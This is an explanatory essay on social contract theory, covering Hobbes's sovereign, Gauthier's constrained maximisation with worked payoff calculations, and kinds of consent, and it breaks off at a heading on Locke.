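# The social contract from Hobbes to Rawls: does justice rest on an agreement no one signed?

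## What the social contract is meant to explain

A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, among the members of a society. Philosophers have used it to justify a society's government, its principles of justice or its morality. The idea has Greek roots, but its modern form dates from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant reworked it over the next century and a half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, it then fell out of favour with political philosophers until the American John Rawls revived it. Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971.

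A state takes part of what people earn, forbids things they would like to do, and locks up those who refuse to comply. The social contract is meant to explain what gives it the right to do so. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, put the question in its most general form: why may anyone tell anyone else what to do? For centuries the usual answer was that God had set rulers over subjects. Paul told the Christians of Rome that there is no authority except from God, and in seventeenth-century England Robert Filmer defended the absolute power of kings on religious grounds. Anyone who believes that people are naturally free and equal, so that nobody is born with a right to rule, needs another answer. The social contract is also meant to explain what makes a state's rules just, since a government with every right to tax may still tax unfairly.

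Agreement looks like the right sort of answer because an ordinary promise creates a duty where there was none. Suppose Ruth promises to get up at five on Friday and drive her neighbour to the airport. She now has a duty to do it, even if she would rather sleep, and her neighbour has a claim on her that nobody else in the street has. The duty comes from Ruth's free choice, not from her neighbour's rank or wisdom. If the citizens of a state had promised one another to obey its laws, the state's right to command them would come from their free choice in the same way. A promise also seems to help with fairness, since a person who accepted terms freely and knowingly has less to complain of than a person who had no say in them.

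Almost nobody has made this promise. New citizens often swear an oath, and so do soldiers and some officials, but nearly everyone else grew up under laws that already applied to them. Critics of consent theory typically accept that consent can create duties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) reports, but they object that too few people have consented. A contract theorist can respond by looking for less obvious signs of agreement than an oath, or can drop the claim that anyone agreed and ask what people would agree to. Whether either response succeeds depends on what the agreement is for.

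### What the agreement is for

Suppose Ruth and three other people rent a house together, with a sheet of rules on the fridge. Everyone puts £20 a week in a jar for food and takes a turn at cleaning, and nobody plays music after eleven.

One thing an agreement can do is create a duty to obey. If Ruth signed the sheet, she owes the others her £20 because she signed it. The political counterpart is *political obligation*, a moral duty to obey the laws of one's own state because they are its laws. Murder would be wrong even if no law forbade it, so a person can have a duty not to murder without having any political obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* frames the question as whether there is a moral duty to do what the law requires just because the law requires it. Political obligation is also different from legal obligation. A tyrant's subjects have a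 legal obligation to pay his taxes because their legal system requires it, but they may have no moral duty to pay him anything.

An agreement can also be used to show that a state, or one of its rules, is justified. In the house, the question is whether the household may properly run a cleaning rota and fine people who skip their turn, when it could leave everyone to clean up as they please. A state's moral right to rule, and so to make and enforce law, is usually called its *legitimacy*. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that legitimacy and political obligation are separate, although many people assume that neither exists without the other, because a right to rule seems to imply a duty to obey. Even if the government of Canada is legitimate, an American at home has no duty to obey its laws on military service. For Stark, a legitimate institution is one that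 is justified, and it takes a further argument to show that any particular person must obey it.

The philosopher John Simmons draws the line differently. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises, a state is justified if having it is morally better than having no state. Its legitimacy is its capacity to impose duties on its particular citizens, which depends on whether they have actually consented. So "legitimate" means roughly "justified" in Stark and much closer to "owed obedience" in Simmons, and many disputes about consent are hard to follow without knowing which sense a writer has in mind.

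The remaining job of the social contract is to determine what justice requires. Suppose the rota assigns Tom, another housemate, the bathroom every week. Even if Tom signed the sheet and the household has every right to run a rota, the rota is unfair. Rawls thought that legitimacy and justice draw on the same political values but that legitimacy demands less, so just institutions are always legitimate, but unjust ones can be legitimate too. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, disagrees that just institutions are always legitimate. He thinks a state might impose an entirely just social order in the wrong way and therefore lack legitimacy.

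Philosophers' interest has shifted between these jobs over time. Hobbes and Locke mainly wanted to explain why, and how far, citizens must obey. Rawls wanted principles for what he called the *basic structure*, a society's main institutions and the way they distribute rights, duties and advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contemporary approaches holds that consent and obligation play almost no role in most modern contract theories, including Rawls's. In those theories, an agreement indicates what people have reason to accept but does not bind anyone as Ruth's promise binds her. That leaves open whether the agreement makes a principle just or is only a sign that it is just. According to the same entry, Rawls is sometimes drawn to the first view, but his considered position is the second.

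### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

When Ruth wrote her name at the bottom of the sheet, she gave *express consent*, which is open agreement, in words or by a recognised sign such as a signature or an oath.

Suppose instead that Tom did not sign anything. He moved in the following spring, somebody pointed out the sheet, and he read it and said nothing. Every Friday since then he has put £20 in the jar, and he eats from the shared shelf. If Tom has consented, he has done so by *tacit consent*, which is actual agreement that a person shows by conduct rather than words. The others might be wrong about what his conduct meant, since he may have thought the £20 was part of the rent, but the argument would still be about something Tom did.

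Will is the awkward case because he was working abroad when the others drew up the rules. Nobody wrote to him, and he comes home to find his name on the rota. The others tell him that he would have agreed if they had asked. Even if they are right, Will has done nothing to express agreement. The others are relying on his *hypothetical consent*, which is agreement that a person never gave but would give under stated conditions.

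People do confuse hypothetical consent with tacit consent. Stark points out that the philosopher Colin McGinn does so in a book review, and she stresses that tacit consent, like express consent, is a form of actual consent. She also warns against confusing hypothetical consent with a real promise that depends on a condition. If Ruth promises to drive her neighbour to the airport provided that the neighbour's own car is still at the garage, she has actually consented, even though the situation is hypothetical. She has to drive if the car is still there on Friday.

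The stated conditions can be close to reality or quite far from it. Will's housemates may mean that Will, exactly as he is, would have said yes if asked by letter, which someone who knew him well could reasonably guess. Or they may mean that he would have agreed if he had known how dirty the kitchen gets, had been more fair-minded, and had not known which bedroom would be his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contemporary approaches calls this second version "doubly counterfactual" because we imagine both that people are asked to agree and that they are improved versions of themselves. Most contract theorists now work with agreements of this sort.

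Jeremy Waldron, quoted by Stark, remarks that asking what people accept is a question about their will, while asking what they *would* accept is a question about the reasons they might have for using their will one way or another. Hypothetical consent therefore more naturally shows that a rule is justified, or just, than creates a duty to obey it, and many philosophers deny that it can bind anyone to anything.

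### The state or morality, gain or respect

The agreements discussed so far have been about government, or about a household standing in for one. A *political* contract theory concerns the state's right to rule, its form, or the principles of justice it upholds. A *moral* contract theory concerns right and wrong in general, including duties, such as honesty, that people would owe each other even if they shared no government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, a person can consistently hold the political theory without the moral one, although most contemporary defenders hold both.

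Stark thinks the important difference between political and moral theory is force. Courts and police enforce political principles, so a political theory has to address at some point when the state may compel people. A moral theory has to show that people have reason to act well of their own accord. The two also differ in how they relate to actual consent. We can at least understand the claim that a tax binds only those who agreed to the system that levies it, but hardly anyone thinks that the duty not to harm others needlessly binds only those who have agreed to it.

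Social contract theories also differ on why the parties agree. *Contractarianism* can mean any social contract theory, which is how Stark uses the word. In its narrower sense, it is the view, descended from Hobbes, that self-interested people agree because each of them gains. In *contractualism*, people look for terms that others, as equals, could reasonably accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces contractualism to Kant in its entry on contractarianism, but to Rousseau in its entry on contractualism.

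Suppose Ruth earns twice what her housemates earn and could move into her own flat tomorrow, and the household has not decided who gets the big bedroom. Contractarian housemates would bargain. Ruth would stay only on terms at least as good as leaving, and the others would rather give something up than lose her share of the rent, so she may well get the big bedroom. Contractualist housemates would ask which arrangement each could justify to the rest, and it is not obvious why Ruth's salary should count as a reason for anyone except Ruth. They might still give her the room, for example because she works from home. Contractarians can also limit the bargaining. David Gauthier, the best-known modern contractarian, requires the parties to start from positions that they did not reach by making others worse off.

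The choice between these starting points depends partly on whom the theorist hopes to convince. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier addresses a person who asks why anyone should pay attention to morality at all. An agreement among people with moral motives would not persuade that person, so Gauthier tries to derive moral rules from rational self-interest alone. T. M. Scanlon, the leading contractualist about morality, assumes that moral agents already want to be able to justify themselves to one another. On his account, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. Contractarians allow that people want to justify themselves to others, but they treat this wish as a strategic one, useful for winning cooperation.

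Gauthier and Scanlon are both mainly moral theorists, but they fall on opposite sides of the distinction about motive. Rawls is a political contractualist. The economist James Buchanan is a political contractarian. He argued that people would accept a constitution to save what they otherwise spend on robbing one another and guarding against robbery. Locke is harder to place. The entry on contemporary approaches groups him, "very roughly", with Hobbes, but the people in Locke's theory are under a moral law before they agree to anything.

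### Glaucon's bargain and four modern contracts

Plato set out a contractarian account of justice some two thousand years before Hobbes. In Book II of the *Republic*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* paraphrases it, Socrates' companion Glaucon explains justice as a compromise. People would most like to wrong others without fear of reprisal, and they most want to avoid being wronged with no power to retaliate. Because they cannot count on getting away with wronging others and they fear being victims themselves, they make laws and covenants in which each gives up wronging others in exchange for some security against being wronged.

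Only people who need the bargain have a motive to keep it. Glaucon illustrates this with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. A man with such a ring could do wrong with impunity, so he would have no motive to keep to the terms. Socrates rejects the whole account and spends most of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake.

Glaucon's theory is a moral contract theory, and a contractarian one in the narrow sense. It primarily explains how justice arose, whereas most later contract theorists have wanted a justification. Plato also gives an early political example, which bases the obligation to obey the law on tacit consent. In the *Crito*, Socrates is awaiting execution and refuses to escape from prison, partly because he has agreed to obey the laws of Athens by staying there when he was free to leave.

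Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau start from a *state of nature*, in which people live without a common political authority. Rawls replaces it with an imagined choice, which he called the *original position*. Scholars disagree about which of these contracts rest on actual consent. Stark classes Hobbes as a hypothetical-consent theorist and Locke and Rousseau as actual-consent theorists. But Hannah Pitkin reads Locke as a hypothetical-consent theorist too, and the entry on contemporary approaches treats consent in Hobbes as a real power to bind oneself.

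| | Who agrees | To what | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbes**, *Leviathan* (1651) | Self-interested people, roughly equal in their power to kill one another | To obey a sovereign with absolute authority | To escape a war of everyone against everyone |
| **Locke**, *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) | Free and equal people already under a natural moral law | To form one political society, accept majority decisions and hand over the power to punish | To protect life, liberty and property through settled laws, judges and enforcement |
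| **Rousseau**, *The Social Contract* (1762) | All the members of a people, as equals | To live under the general will, which is what citizens will when they aim at the common good | To have the protection of a state and remain free, under laws they make themselves |
| **Rawls**, *A Theory of Justice* (1971) | Imagined choosers who do not know their own class, talents, sex, race or aims | To principles of justice for the basic structure | Each wants to do well and might turn out to be anyone |

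## Hobbes and Gauthier: agreement because everyone gains

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I. He wanted to show that people who care above all about staying alive have good reason to accept a government with almost unlimited power. The argument does not depend on anybody's goodwill, so if it works, it should work even for selfish people. Three centuries later, Gauthier thought that Hobbes was right about what selfish people need from one another, but that they could get much of it without fear of a sovereign.

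### From equality to the sovereign

Hobbes points out in *Leviathan* that although some people are stronger or cleverer than others, the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. So nobody is powerful enough to be safe. This rough equality also gives people similar hopes of getting what they want, and when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies.

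Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in human nature. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, which in his time meant distrust, makes them attack for safety, since a man who has planted a field can expect others to come and take it, and his best protection is to strike first. Glory makes them attack over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Where no common power keeps these motives in check, people are in a war of every man against every man. This war lasts as long as people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when no one is fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Nobody then farms, builds or trades much, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

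Hobbes expected readers to find this insulting. He asks them why they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even against their own children and servants, when laws and armed officers protect them.

In this condition, Hobbes says, everyone has a *right of nature*, the liberty to use his own power as he thinks best to preserve his life. Almost anything might help him survive, so everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. Such a right is worth little, because it puts no duty on anybody else. A *law of nature* is a rule, found by reason, that forbids a person to do what would destroy his life. The first law is to seek peace where there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to everything when others are willing to do the same, and to be content with as much liberty against them as one would allow them against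 oneself. Others must be willing too, because a person who gave up the right alone would make himself their prey.

The third law requires people to keep their covenants. A covenant is a contract in which at least one side performs later, so the other has to trust him. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant. But in the state of nature, a covenant of mutual trust is void if either side reasonably suspects that the other will not perform, and there are nearly always grounds for suspicion. The person who performs first has only the other's word, and "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". People therefore need a power that can make breaking a covenant worse for them than keeping it.

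They create this power by a covenant in which each person agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to a particular man or assembly, provided that the other does so too. They also *authorise* this sovereign, which means that they accept his actions as their own, much as a client answers for what a lawyer does on his behalf, although a client can dismiss a lawyer. Hobbes concludes that the subjects can never claim that the sovereign has broken the covenant and that they are free, because the covenant is only among them and he has promised them nothing. He also concludes that the sovereign cannot do them an injustice, because they have authorised whatever he does. Hobbes does allow that a sovereign can act wickedly and answer for it to God.

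The sovereign can be an assembly, though Hobbes prefers a monarch. Either one decides on war and peace, appoints the judges, settles who owns what, and controls which opinions people may teach. Hobbes refuses to limit this power because somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had gone beyond the limit. If each subject judges, the old quarrels return. If some other body judges and can enforce its judgment, that body is the real sovereign.

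### Fear, conquest and self-defence

People who make a covenant to escape violent death make it out of fear. If fear cancelled consent, Hobbes's sovereign would have no authority, so Hobbes has to hold that covenants made from fear are binding. His example is a prisoner of war who is freed in return for promising a ransom. The prisoner has received his life in exchange for money, and Hobbes thinks he owes the money unless some law forbids him to pay. In Hobbes's view, fear is a motive for choosing and does not take the choice away. Elsewhere he describes a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid that the ship will sink, and says the man does this willingly, since he could have refused.

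By the same reasoning, a conqueror can rule by consent. Hobbes thinks people who submit to a conqueror out of fear of him are as obliged to obey as people who set up a sovereign out of fear of one another. The conqueror's right comes from the promise of the defeated to obey him in return for their lives and bodily liberty, not from the victory itself. A captive kept in chains has made no such promise, and may escape or even kill his captor. Hobbes also bases a parent's rule over a child on the child's consent.

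On this view, almost any government strong enough to kill its subjects could claim that they consented to its rule by obeying in exchange for their lives. The ransom case also seems less clear than Hobbes suggests. Many people would agree that the prisoner chose to promise, and chose sensibly, but deny that a captor can acquire a claim to money by threatening to kill someone.

Hobbes holds that subjects keep the right to resist those who come to kill them. People give up rights in order to gain something, and nobody could gain by giving up this one. If a person's words seem to do so, Hobbes concludes that the speaker cannot have understood what they meant. He extends the point to wounds, chains and imprisonment. So a murderer whom the sovereign has justly condemned may still fight the executioner, and neither does the other an injustice. A subject may also refuse an order to kill himself.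 The duty to obey ends altogether when the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects.

The exception is narrow, since Hobbes gives nobody the liberty to resist the sovereign in defence of someone else. But he does allow rebels who already face death to band together to save their lives. It is also hard to see who except the subject can judge whether his life is in danger, and the covenant was supposed to end private judgment of that sort.

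### Is the problem greed or distrust?

Modern writers often explain Hobbes's state of nature with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the version in Gauthier (1983), *The Incompleat Egoist*, two prisoners, Jack and Zack, each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each gets a heavy sentence, and if both stay silent, each gets a light one. If only one confesses, he gets the lightest sentence and the other gets the heaviest. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

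Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) uses the same form to set out the choice between keeping and giving up the right to use force. Suppose Ada and Ben live in neighbouring valleys with no government. Ada's payoff is before the comma and Ben's is after it.

| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada keeps the peace** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Ada attacks** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

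Attacking raises Ada's payoff from 2/3 to 1 if Ben keeps the peace, and from 0 to 1/3 if he attacks. Ben is in the same position, so both attack and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by keeping the peace. A promise beforehand makes no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

The problem can get worse with more people. In an example that Gauthier adapts from the political scientist Russell Hardin, each of ten people can pay $5 for something that gives each of the ten a $1 benefit. If everyone pays, everyone is $5 better off. But each person is $4 better off not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays.

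A sovereign can solve such problems by punishing people. If Ada and Ben each face a penalty of more than 1/3 for attacking, peace becomes the better choice for each, whatever the other does. This supports Hobbes's claim that people need an enforcer, but not his claim that the enforcer's power must be unlimited, since a modest penalty that reliably follows an attack is enough here.

The table also fits only some of the people Hobbes describes. Some "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" but cannot survive by defence alone, because others enjoy conquest and keep adding to their power. Such a person would rather live in peace with a peaceful neighbour than rob him. We can represent this by swapping the two highest payoffs, so that mutual peace is worth 1 and attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 2/3.

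Ada's best choice now depends on what she expects of Ben. With these numbers, she should keep the peace if she thinks he is more likely than not to do the same, and attack otherwise. Ben may be just as modest as Ada, but he knows that she might fear him and that her fear would make her dangerous. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and two people in it can end up at war even though neither wants anything the other has.

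Hobbes's second law of nature fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. It says that a person should give up his right to everything when others will do so too. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning that Ben was going to disarm would give Ada no reason to disarm, since she would still gain by attacking him. But Hobbes also lists competition as a separate cause of quarrel, and he blames broken covenants on ambition and avarice as well as distrust. He probably has in mind a mixed population, in which a greedy or vain minority makes it dangerous for everyone else to be trusting.

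How much government people need depends partly on which problem they have. If nearly everyone would gain by attacking, the state has to threaten nearly everyone with punishment. If most people would keep the peace with anyone they could trust, the state mainly has to restrain the minority who wouldn't and reassure the rest, and a state with limited powers might well be able to do that.

### The Foole

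In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why people should keep a covenant when they could gain by breaking it. He gives this question to a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. In a passage quoted by Esmaeili (2021) in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, the Foole argues that since each man's preservation is his own business, it cannot be against reason to keep or break covenants as it suits him. He would still happily make an agreement and hope that the other side kept it.

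Suppose Ben has spent a month guarding Ada's barn against raiders because she promised to guard his the next month. Her grain is now safe, so what reason does she have to keep her promise?

Hobbes considers only cases in which the other party has already performed, as Ben has, or in which a power can enforce the covenant. He replies that we should judge an action by what the person could reasonably expect, so if Ada breaks her word and happens to profit, she may still have taken a foolish risk. The risk is enormous because nobody can survive the state of nature without allies. A person who breaks covenants, and so shows that he thinks it reasonable to break them, can get into a defensive alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on that.

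This is a good reply to someone who breaks his word openly when his life depends on his allies. It is much less convincing when the breach is secret or the stakes are small. Ada might pretend to be ill. A subject of a well-run state might take payment in cash and not declare it. Hobbes could insist that nobody can ever be sure of getting away with it, but the Foole needs only a good enough chance of a large enough gain.

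Hobbes's reply also can't be too strong or too weak. If the fear of losing allies were enough to make people keep their covenants, they would not need a sovereign. If it counted for little, the sovereign's own soldiers and tax collectors would cheat him whenever he was not looking, and he could not watch them all. So Hobbes needs this fear to be strong enough to keep an army together but too weak to keep the peace among people without a government.

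### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier accepts that Hobbes's sovereign can solve the prisoner's dilemma, but enforcement is expensive and leaves people just as ready to cheat when nobody will catch them. He wanted to show that a self-interested person has reason to accept what he calls an internal constraint, and so to cooperate even when she could gain by cheating. He had once thought this impossible, writing in a 1967 paper that advantage could not by itself justify accepting a real disadvantage. He later changed his mind and set out the full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

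Gauthier's main idea is to ask which disposition would benefit a person, whereas Hobbes and the Foole argue about which action would. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even if she could gain more by exploiting them. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so she does not let known cheats take advantage of her.

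Esmaeili sets out an argument for straightforward maximising that Gauthier rejects. With the payoffs in the table above, a straightforward maximiser gets 1 from a cooperative partner, while a constrained maximiser gets only 2/3. Both get 1/3 from an uncooperative partner, so it seems better to be straightforward. Gauthier objects that this assumes other people will treat someone the same way whichever disposition she has. If they can see her disposition, constrained maximisers will cooperate with her only if she is constrained too. Suppose half the population is constrained, half is straightforward, and everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser then always gets 1/3, while a constrained maximiser gets 2/3 half the time and 1/3 half the time, which averages 1/2.

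Gauthier claims that this argument, unlike the argument that honesty is good for one's reputation, would apply to a person who knew she would face such a choice only once in her life. She would gain because her partner could tell beforehand what she was like.

Real people cannot read each other so well, so Gauthier supposes that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

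Everyone can count on 1/3, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when she meets another and they succeed in cooperating, which has a chance of rp. She loses her 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which has a chance of (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains a further 2/3 when he exploits somebody, which has a chance of rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

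Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better if rp > (1 + r)q, that is, if p/q > (1 + r)/r.

Gauthier's own condition is more general. If the payoffs are 1 for exploiting someone, u″ for cooperation, u′ for non-cooperation and 0 for being exploited, p/q must exceed (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]. Esmaeili quotes this condition from Gauthier's essay "Maximization Constrained". When u″ is 2/3 and u′ is 1/3, the expression becomes 2 + (1 − r)/r, which equals (r + 1)/r.

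| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must be more than | If p is 80%, q must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 7% |
| 25% | 5 | 16% |
| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 75% | 2.33 | 34% |
| Nearly 100% | 2 | 40% |

If half of a population are constrained maximisers, with p at 80% and q at 20%, a constrained maximiser can expect a payoff of about 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser 0.40. If q rises to 30%, the payoffs become about 0.42 and 0.43, so straightforward maximisers do better. A fairly small change in people's ability to spot cheats can therefore reverse the result.

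The share of cooperators matters just as much. If p/q is 4, people have reason to become constrained when more than a third of the population already is, and reason to give up constraint below that share. The first constrained maximiser among straightforward ones gains nothing, because she has nobody to cooperate with. On these figures, choosing a disposition resembles the assurance game, since being trustworthy is worthwhile if enough other people are. Gauthier can explain why members of a cooperative society have reason to stay cooperative, but he has more trouble explaining how straightforward maximisers could have started one.

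In a related criticism, Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person who enters a population of rule-followers who are not themselves rational actors. In the calculation above, r is a fixed fact about other people. But if everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, r is the result of their choices, and none of them can treat it as fixed.

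### Would it be better to fake it?

The Foole's obvious answer to Gauthier is to pretend to be trustworthy. Parfit (2001) remarks that appearing trustworthy while really being prudent would be even better for us, since others would still make agreements with us and we could break them whenever that benefited us. According to Parfit, Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to keep up this pretence, so on balance we would do better to be trustworthy. In his 1983 lecture, Gauthier admits that pretence could be the rational policy in some circumstances. He denies only that it always must be, because others may be too good at detecting it or the strain may be too great.

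That reply is sensible, but it makes the case for morality depend on how well a person can lie. The values of p and q are averages over a population. A skilled con artist, whose chance of deceiving people is far higher than average, may have no reason to become constrained. Gauthier set out to give reasons to people who do not already care about morality, so he needed to convince people like the con artist.

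A further problem arises even for people who are bad at lying. Suppose Ada really has become a constrained maximiser, and Ben guarded her barn because he could see that she had. Now it is her turn, but Ben is about to move away, nobody else knows about her promise, and she will lose a month's work if she keeps it. Gauthier thinks keeping it is rational because it was rational for her to acquire the disposition that now leads her to do so. His critics reply that a useful disposition can lead to irrational actions.

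A shopkeeper might be so stubborn that he would rather die than hand over the money in his till. Robbers can see this and leave him alone, so his stubbornness is good for him. But if a robber who has not noticed it points a gun at him, it would surely be irrational for him to die for £200, however useful his stubbornness has been. If so, we need some other reason to think that Ada is rational to keep her promise. Gauthier cannot easily dismiss cases like this, because he applied his own argument to deterrent threats.

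This objection is hard to answer well for anyone who assumes, as Gauthier does, that reasons for action come from a person's own aims. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that parents who cared only about their child's own success would often have reason to raise her to be honest, even though her honesty would sometimes leave her worse off.

### What the parties agree to

As Esmaeili explains, Gauthier argues that a constrained maximiser should cooperate only when the result is close to fair and does not waste benefits that the parties could have had. If others knew that she would accept any terms that left her even slightly better off, they would offer her as little as possible.

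Gauthier works out what is fair by imagining the parties bargaining under a rule he calls *minimax relative concession*. Suppose Ada can produce 10 sacks of grain a year on her own, and Ben can produce 40. Together they can produce 100. Each starts by claiming the most they could get without leaving the other worse off than working alone, so Ada claims 60 and Ben claims 90. These claims add up to 150, so at least one of them must concede something.

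A person's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up. Ada could go from 10 sacks to 60, a gain of 50, so if she settles for 35 sacks, she concedes half. The rule selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Here Ada and Ben both concede half, so Ada gets 35 sacks and Ben gets 65. Gauthier thinks no rational bargainer would agree to concede a larger proportion than others need to.

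Ben does much better than Ada because he started with more, so the division depends on what counts as the starting point. Suppose Ben steals 20 of his 40 sacks from Ada every year. Without the thefts, she would start with 30 and he with 20, and the same rule would give her 55 and him 45.

Gauthier excludes the stolen grain with a *proviso*, which he adapts from Locke's account of property. Lehning (1990) reports in *Right Constraints?* that it forbids people to worsen the situation of others unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own. Ben has worsened Ada's situation if she is worse off than she could have expected to be without him. She would have had her 20 sacks, so the thefts violate the proviso. The proviso does allow him to refuse to show her how he grows so much, because refusing only fails to improve her situation.

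Gauthier and Hobbes disagree about whether agreements made under coercion are binding. Suppose a master offers to put away the whip if his slaves agree to go on working for him. Hobbes would say that slaves who accepted in return for freedom of movement had bound themselves. Gauthier thinks they have no reason to keep the agreement once the whip is gone, because its terms only reflect the coercion it was supposed to replace.

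Most people will find Gauthier's answer more attractive, but his theory may not justify it. If Ada cannot stop the thefts, 35 sacks are still much better for her than 10, so she has some reason to keep the unfair bargain. Ben may well ask why he should give up his advantage before the bargaining starts. The proviso looks more like a moral conviction about theft than a rule that purely self-interested people would have to accept.

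### Does the theory favour the strong?

In Hobbes's theory, the weak are protected by the threat they pose to others. If anyone can kill anyone, even the strong have reason to make peace on equal terms. But this does not help people who cannot threaten anyone, and a conqueror with a loyal army can get obedience on whatever terms he likes. Gauthier's proviso protects the weak better, because it forbids the strong to improve their bargaining position by force or theft.

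But the proviso does not correct for differences in talent and luck. Gauthier wants the parties to be fully aware of their own circumstances and abilities, whereas Rawls's choosers know nothing about theirs. So a gifted person can demand more than an ungifted one, and somebody with nothing to offer has no bargaining power. A defender of Gauthier could say that the gifted need unequal terms to have a reason to keep the agreement, because they can often do quite well without everyone else and might refuse terms that ignored this. That may be a good reason to expect unequal terms, but few people who did not already accept the contractarian approach would think it made them just.

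### Obligation or only prudence?

A burglar who avoids a street because it has cameras is acting prudently, without recognizing any duty to the people who live there. The Foole's question suggests that Hobbes's subjects may obey the law for the same sort of reason.

Hobbes does say that a man who has given away a right is "obliged, or bound" not to take it back, and that taking it back is a kind of absurdity, like contradicting what one said at the beginning of an argument. But he adds that these bonds get their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking them. At the end of chapter 15 he describes the laws of nature as conclusions about how to preserve oneself, which are properly laws only if we think of them as God's commands. Some scholars have taken God's command to be the real basis of obligation in Hobbes. Without it, he can explain why a subject who broke the law would usually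 be foolish and would be going back on his covenant. But he has much less to say to a subject who could break it safely and does not mind contradicting himself.

Gauthier gets closer to the ordinary idea of duty. A constrained maximiser keeps her word even when she could gain by breaking it, without checking each time whether honesty benefits her. However, nobody in Gauthier's theory has actually given their word. Harman (2009) warns in *Rationality in Agreement* that the title *Morals by Agreement* is potentially misleading because it suggests that moral principles arise from an agreement, actual or hypothetical. As Mintoff describes the theory, a person ought to do what she would agree to do after rational bargaining from a rational starting point. Her reason to comply is that people with her disposition do better.

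This leaves out the other party. If Ada takes Ben's month of work and gives nothing back, Ben's complaint is that she has wronged him, not that she has chosen a disposition that will make her worse off. Gauthier could reply that the person he is arguing with does not yet see why wronging Ben should matter to her, and needs a reason she can recognise. That is fair, but a reason for her to have moral feelings towards Ben does not explain what she owes him. The theory is weaker still as an account of *political* obligation, because a constrained maximiser has reason to follow fair and useful rules in any country, but no reason to obey her own state's laws just because they are its laws.

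### Is life without a state really so bad?

Hobbes's argument also relies on the claim that people without a government live in a war of all against all. He believed this "was never generally so, over all the world", but that many of the peoples of America lived that way in his own day. He also pointed to civil wars, and to kings, who have no power above them and keep their weapons trained on one another.

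*What Can the State of Nature Justify?* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, spring 2026) argues that no existing account of the state of nature justifies the authority of the state, mainly because none gives an empirically plausible picture of how people live without a state. It argues that these accounts are best understood as attempts to justify morality, or authority in general.

Widerquist, in *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, had already made a similar objection. He argues that most contractarian justifications of the state need what he calls the "Hobbesian hypothesis", the claim that all people are better off under a state than they would be outside one. He also argues that this is an empirical claim about all stateless societies. He thinks the anthropological evidence from the many small-scale societies without a state is enough to cast doubt on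 the hypothesis, if not to refute it.

A contractarian in the narrow sense wants to justify the state to each person by showing that he or she gains from it. Showing that people in states live longer or are richer on average would not be enough. Prisoners and people who sleep on the street also live under the state's authority, so they too must be better off with a state than they would be without one.

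A follower of Hobbes could answer that we should compare life under a state with what would happen if that state collapsed. Eight million people in a city cannot go back to living in small bands. Hobbes himself invites this comparison when he says that civil war shows what life without a common power would be like. This seems to be the best reply available, and it makes the argument much more plausible but its conclusion more modest. The argument gives people who already depend on a state a reason not to destroy it, but it is no objection to people who have always managed without one. It would also support almost any government that keeps order, good or bad.

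The anthropological evidence is less of a problem for Gauthier, because his theory is mainly about morality and does not depend on life without a state being a war. His calculation may even help explain how stateless societies keep the peace. In a small group whose members have known each other all their lives, cooperators can easily recognise one another and cheats find it hard to hide, so p is high and q is low. In a city of strangers, q is likely to be much higher, and people need courts and police more.

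## Locke: government by consent actually given

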